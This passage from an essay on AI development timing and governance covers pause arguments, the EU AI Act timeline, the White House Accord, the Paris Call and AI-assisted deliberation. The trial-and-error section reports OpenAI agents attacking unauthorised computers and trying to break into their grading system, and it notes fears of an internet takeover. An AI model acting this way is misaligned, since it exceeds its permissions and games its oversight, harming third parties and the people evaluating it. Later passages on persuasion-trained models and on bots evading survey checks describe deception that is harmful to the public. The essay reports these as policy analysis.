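The calculation easily justifies waiting two years for useful research, so it supports Amodei's slowdown if a year or two of research would help as much as he hopes. It justifies a twenty-year ban only if the ban would remove most of the risk from superintelligence, so it does not support a long pause that people waste.

In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom emphasises that his argument covers only people now alive and leaves out the effect of extinction on future generations, along with other factors that an overall judgement would need. Many people also care whether their children and their society survive, and would not trade that for a longer life. The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas a company that builds superintelligence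 takes the risk on everyone's behalf.

Some opponents of a pause fear that it would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on enormous investment, and that investors who lost confidence during a pause would be slow to return. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds this worry hard to understand, because people are unlikely to forget a technology as valuable as its supporters expect. Biologists did return to recombinant DNA after their pause, though it lasted only seven months. Grace's reply is convincing about a permanent halt but doesn't address Bostrom's point, since even a delay that ends after twenty years comes too late for many people.

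### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton reject the idea that there is one deadline to delay. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies change society enormously, but over decades, because people are slow to reorganise their work around them. Factory owners took about 40 years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, partly because they had to redesign their buildings.

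On this view, trying to predict the date of superintelligence is a poor use of time. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to cope with whatever goes wrong. For example, fixing insecure software helps against criminals whether or not they use AI. Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations may do harm, because it concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on those few never making a mistake.

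Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They say their argument is about adoption and would hold even if models improved quickly, so readers who warmed to it because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. For the same reason, the impressive models of 2026 do not refute it. Narayanan still held the main conclusion in 2026.

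However, the AI industry itself adopts AI almost as soon as it exists. Engineers at Anthropic don't have to rebuild a factory or wait for a regulator before they use a new model to write code. Slow adoption in hospitals and schools may give their staff decades to adjust, but it would not slow an intelligence explosion inside a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a system in a data centre still has to act through the slow outside world. That reply is strong for employment but weaker for cyberattacks, which can spread in hours.

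Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that AI programming better versions of itself is an old Silicon Valley trope. METR's finding that AI has already helped double Anthropic's pace of improvement makes the idea of AI improving itself much harder to dismiss, although it does not show that the process leads to superintelligence.

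The essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts that AI is comparable to earlier technologies, but argues that farming and industry both harmed most of the people they first affected. Early farmers often had worse diets and more disease than the hunter-gatherers before them. The essay gives two-to-one odds that, even if AI leads to a good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it did more harm than good for some of the time before then.

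The essay's evidence is uneven. Some of its examples came from ChatGPT, in answer to what the writer admits was a leading question, and its figure of over a third of Britons working in factories in 1840 is far too high. The writer also concedes that vaccines and sanitation helped people from the start. But the better evidence on Britain supports the main point, since wages lagged behind output for about sixty years and handloom weavers lost their livelihoods. Slow change gives a society time to adjust but does not ensure that the people who lose their work are compensated.

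Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, offers some reassurance from the same history, because societies eventually learned to govern every earlier technological upheaval. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if a technology had destroyed a civilisation, nobody would have been left to record that case.

### Trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known argument against planning too far ahead. He distinguished anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. He argued that most predicted dangers never happen and many real ones surprise everybody, so money spent on the wrong predictions is unavailable when the real problem arrives. He added that people learn what is safe largely by trying things and making small mistakes,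 so forbidding every trial that might cause harm stops them from learning.

Suppose planners can think of twenty dangers, two of which will happen, and have enough money to prevent five. If they choose the five at random, they will prevent a quarter of the harm on average. They would do better to spend the same money on hospitals, backup systems and emergency funds if these reduced the damage from any danger by 40 percent. But if the planners could predict well enough to have a 50 percent chance of preventing each danger that will happen, prevention would be the better choice.

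Wildavsky thought anticipation made sense where people could reliably predict a danger and knew how to prevent it. The usual reply on AI is that prevention can be worth attempting even when neither condition holds. Reducing damage by 40 percent means very little if the danger is human extinction, and people cannot learn by trial and error if an error kills everyone. The theft of a model, or a group using AI to take permanent control of a government, would be less extreme but also hard to reverse.

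A recent accident supports both arguments. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers they had not been told to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. Amodei cites the incident as one of the two things that convinced him to slow down, so at least one company learned from a small mistake, as Wildavsky would have wanted. But Amodei also fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Trial and error works as long as people correct their mistakes faster than the mistakes grow. A slowdown can give them more time to do so, provided companies keep experimenting on models weak enough to fail safely.

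### What the disagreement comes down to

Much of the dispute concerns how fast institutions can move. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat that speed as nearly fixed, and the vaccine meeting is a fair example. But regulators approved those vaccines within a year of the start of the pandemic, when ten years had been more usual. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds that the expectation of advanced AI could itself provoke mass movements, political conflict and sudden changes of policy. If he is right, governments may act much sooner than their ordinary record suggests, though they may also act badly, as hurried groups often do.

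Under a test Makrehchi proposes, AI is behaving like earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and the law adapt to it within years, but something new is happening if it overwhelms them within months. Officials can use this test only after the change has begun, so it is more useful for deciding whether to expand preparations than whether to begin them. Another of his tests is whether AI materially improves its own training without human oversight. AI at Anthropic had not reached that point when METR studied the company in the autumn of 2026.

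People who disagree about whether mistakes are reversible often have different mistakes in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for a school that buys a bad AI tutor, which it can replace next term. Christiano is thinking of a stolen superintelligence. A government could reasonably let schools choose tutors by trial and error and still require companies to secure their most powerful models before improving them. The harder cases are in between, such as a government department that gradually hands its work to AI and loses the staff who could take it back.

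AI could also shorten the response time, but probably not in proportion to its speed. Suppose officials planning the seven-year retraining programme spend half of the three years before construction on research and drafting, and AI does that work ten times as fast. Those three years would shrink to 1.65, and the whole response would take 5.65 years instead of 7. Hearings, votes, hiring and construction would take up the rest of the time. AI would save more time if officials let it make decisions as well as inform them, but they would then need to know that it shared the public's aims, which is the problem Christiano and Lifland want more time to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building and testing AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and policy advice now. Officials could then spend a few years, if they have that long, comparing the tools' advice on ordinary questions with the results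 before relying on it for decisions they can't reverse.

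## What governments and the public have done with the time, 2023 to 2026

People who disagree about how fast institutions can react to AI can now look at some actual response times. The main duties in the European Union's AI Act will take effect more than six and a half years after the Act was first proposed. In the United States, six companies signed a safety accord about a week after one of their leaders thought of it, but nobody can enforce it. Public worry helped prompt the accord, though the public had no part in writing it.

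### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few practices, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and regulate "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. Makers of high-risk systems would have to test and document them and make sure a person could oversee them. The proposal included no duties for general-purpose models, which have no single use to classify.

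This gap became obvious after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The member governments agreed on their version of the law a week later, but left the Commission to settle most of the detail on general-purpose systems later. The European Parliament added specific duties in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing them with codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both young AI companies, had lobbied against the duties.

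Negotiators settled the matter in December 2023, after about 36 hours of talks over three days. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. A model counts as one of the most powerful by default if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law, which is sensible because negotiators chose it quickly.

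| Stage, for stand-alone high-risk systems | Period | Months (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and Parliament settle their positions | April 2021 to June 2023 | 26 |
| They negotiate with each other | June to December 2023 | 6 |
| Lawyers finish the text, both sides vote, the law enters into force | December 2023 to August 2024 | 8 |
| Original time to prepare | August 2024 to August 2026 | 24 |
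| Postponement | August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 |

Deciding therefore took about 40 months, and implementing the decision will take about another 40.

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The final version took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the high-risk duties would have started. Those duties now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. They apply to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Companies could not be certain of the new dates until a few weeks before the original deadline, so those that had prepared on time gained the least from the postponement.

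The EU postponed only some of the duties. Those for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The amending law also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

### What caused the delay

Drafting and negotiation took up most of the first 40 months. The late additions on general-purpose models probably added a few months at most, because Parliament was still working on its position when ChatGPT appeared. Negotiators also spent much of the three days of talks in December 2023 arguing about police use of face recognition.

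One reason for the 16-month postponement was to have standards and guidelines ready before the rules applied, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Companies needed technical standards to know, for example, what counts as an adequate test of a hiring system. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the date.

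Companies had also been lobbying for more time. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Within days, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. It could instead have written temporary specifications, which the AI Act allows when standards are late. The missing standards were a real problem, but they also gave companies that already wanted a delay a respectable argument for one. It is unclear how much of the 16-month delay was due to the missing standards and how much to lobbying.

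### The White House Accord

The American government has relied mainly on promises from companies. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their AI systems, partly with independent experts, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). That October, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June 2026, he signed an order that set up a voluntary way for companies to give the government access to advanced models before release, according to Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles.

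The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) began at a state dinner in late September 2026, where Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, gathered support for it. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page text at a White House lunch. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder also attended, but their companies did not sign.

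The companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor to check them and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text had no penalties or dates, though it said "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later.

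On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
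- Also by 31 January, each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

Dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December, write undemanding standards in January and still comply fully. The controls are meant to address a relevant danger. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* mentions stopping models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", and OpenAI's agents had entered systems in this way that year.

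If the companies hire their auditors on time, the response will be complete three months after the signing and nearly three and a half years after July 2023, when four of the six first promised some outside testing. EU lawmakers worked more slowly but started earlier, so their requirements to test the most powerful models and report serious incidents had been law for over a year when the accord appeared. Meta had refused to sign the EU's voluntary code on how to meet those requirements.

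### The Paris Call and the UN

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models and to build ways to shut them down, including during training and internal use, which rules on released products may not cover. They also agreed to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone promised to share warnings about serious incidents.

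The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary took part without signing, and that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The declaration sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk.

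On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries had made a similar appeal, calling for stronger human control over the most advanced AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France was not among them. Seven weeks later, the Paris text cited that appeal as groundwork. Governments can evidently produce declarations quickly, but turning them into common tests will take longer. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

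At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave member states a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A first agreement could cover safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

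| | White House Accord | Paris Call | UN call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September | 9 November | 23 November |
| Who agreed | The US president and six companies | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Nobody yet; Guterres made the request |
| Notable absences | Microsoft, Amazon | United States, China, Google, Meta | |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |
| Position in early December 2026 | Companies had agreed dates, the first of them 31 December | More governments had signed; no dates | Requested date of November 2027 |

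A year is short for a treaty, but governments agreed the Montreal Protocol on ozone within about nine months of the start of formal talks in December 1986. They already had a framework convention, though, and the United States was pushing for cuts. A secretary-general can't make countries negotiate, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, almost eleven months before the deadline he asked them to meet.

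The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for such an agreement, have done less together. During the Chinese president's visit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump did not go further because he thought the United States was already winning. "Why would I want to do anything?" he said, as quoted by Rugaber and colleagues.

### Who took part

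The EU consulted the most people. More than 1,200 individuals and organisations answered its first consultation in 2020, an elected Parliament rewrote the proposal, and about 1,000 participants later joined in drafting the code for general-purpose models. Unlike most citizens, large companies could afford to follow the process for years. Negotiators made the final compromises in closed meetings, as they do for most EU laws.

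The accord involved far fewer people. Zuckerberg, its chief architect, and Huang, its main promoter, both want to press ahead with AI at full speed, whereas executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The accord provides for checks on how companies control their models but doesn't limit how fast they improve them, which is unsurprising given the two men's views. Having so few people write it did help get rivals who disagree about the pace to sign it within a week.

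Four research and civil society groups supported the Paris Call, and Sierra Leone was the only low-income country on either list. Poorer countries had more influence in Barbados, where participants wanted shared regional pools of AI chips so that every country could have basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN has also set up a Global Dialogue, in which every country can take part, and a scientific panel to give them the same evidence. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council that countries must use both "to build effective cooperation". But the Dialogue cannot compel the few companies and countries that build the most advanced models to cooperate.

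Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly, and have since at least 2023. In a poll that the research centre AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In July 2023, a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The two polls asked different questions, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that worry has fallen.

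Polls can be done quickly, but a person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a pause, a retraining programme or just fewer data centres nearby. Few respondents have had to weigh a slowdown against a drawback such as a Chinese lead. The polls are good evidence that the public would support some government action, but weak evidence of which policies it would support.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

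Citizens' assemblies try to find out what people think after they have had time to learn about an issue. Organisers choose people by lottery, adjust the group to resemble the population, let it question experts and then ask it for recommendations. The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did something similar for genetic engineering in 1976, although the city manager picked its members. Assemblies on AI have been fairly quick, but their effect on policy has varied widely.

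| Assembly | Size and length | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' juries for Britain's data protection regulator, 2019 | 36 people in two cities, five days | Informed the regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions |
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 people, under a week | No clear effect on the government's AI summit, held the same week |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people, three weekends | Finished after Parliament had approved the AI Act |
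| Taiwan's online assembly on deceptive content, 2024 | About 450 people, one day | Supported measures that became law within four months |

The British jurors cared much more about getting an explanation when AI helped to decide on a job or a criminal matter than when it diagnosed a stroke, where they mostly wanted accuracy. The regulator and its partner, the Alan Turing Institute, had expected a more general demand for explanations, but the juries led them to emphasise context in their 2020 guidance.

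The Belgian panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024. The European Parliament voted for the AI Act on 13 March, before the panel's last weekend. The panel could still suggest how Europe should use AI in future, but it had started too late to change the law that most affected its subject.

Taiwan provides the best evidence that wide participation can be quick. Scammers were using advertisements with faked videos of celebrities to cheat people out of their savings. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, selected a group of about 450 volunteers that resembled the population, and had them discuss the problem online in small groups. The volunteers strongly supported making social media platforms verify who was paying for advertisements. In July, Taiwan's parliament included a requirement of this kind in an anti-fraud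 law.

Much of this account comes from Audrey Tang, the minister who ran the process. The government might well have passed the law without the assembly, since few voters would defend fraudsters, but the consultation clearly did not delay it.

Larger assemblies also measure opinion more reliably. The 95 percent margin of error on a proportion near one half is about 0.98/√n, where n is the number of people, or about 5 percentage points for 450 people and 13 for 60. A vote of 33 to 27 in a panel of 60 is therefore weak evidence of which side the country would take. The formula also assumes that people who accept an invitation are like those who ignore it, which is doubtful. A small panel is more useful for finding objections and compromises that officials had missed than for measuring opinion.

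Companies have also consulted the public about AI. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a weekend of online discussion about chatbots with more than 1,500 people in four countries. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle from the project, on treating disabled people well, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. This effect was real but small, and neither company had promised to follow the public's recommendations.

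### AI-assisted deliberation

Discussion in small groups needs trained moderators, which makes it expensive to include thousands of people. Some researchers hope that AI can do part of their work. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works in rounds:

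1. About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election to choose the winner.
4. People criticise the winning statement, and the system uses the criticisms to produce a better one.

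More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, which is a useful but modest advantage, since 50 percent would mean no preference. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points, and the final statements reflected dissenters' criticisms as well as the majority's view. The participants never spoke to each other, and the system did not check whether their claims were true.

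Later trials used similar methods outside the laboratory. Between April and July 2024, Konya and colleagues used language models and repeated voting to develop joint statements with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*, 2025). At least 84 percent of participants on each side supported the statements. That is impressive a few months into a war, but people who already work for peace are easier to bring together than their governments.

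Over about a month in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's. An AI tool from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted roughly 4,000 ideas, more than half of which won at least 80 percent agreement. Officials could not easily have read and grouped so many ideas in that time. However, the participants were self-selected, and people agree more easily that a town needs more restaurants than on who should pay for a road.

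Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans and found them less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, and more doubtful about its quality. People with a favourable view of AI were less put off, so an AI-run assembly on how to regulate AI could attract too many of them, even if the software treated every participant fairly.

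Deliberate manipulation is a greater danger. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked to AI models about political issues. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI mediator has a different purpose, but whoever runs it chooses its instructions and could make it slightly favor one side, which would be hard for any single group of five to notice.

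Fake participants are a problem even when the mediator is honest. In 2017, an American regulator received more than 22 million public comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make such comments more convincing. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of the checks meant to catch careless or automated answers. An open website can gather opinions in days, but officials can no longer assume that people wrote them. Inviting people by lottery and checking their identity is a good defence. This adds perhaps a few weeks, which is short compared with the 40 months the EU spent deciding on the AI Act.
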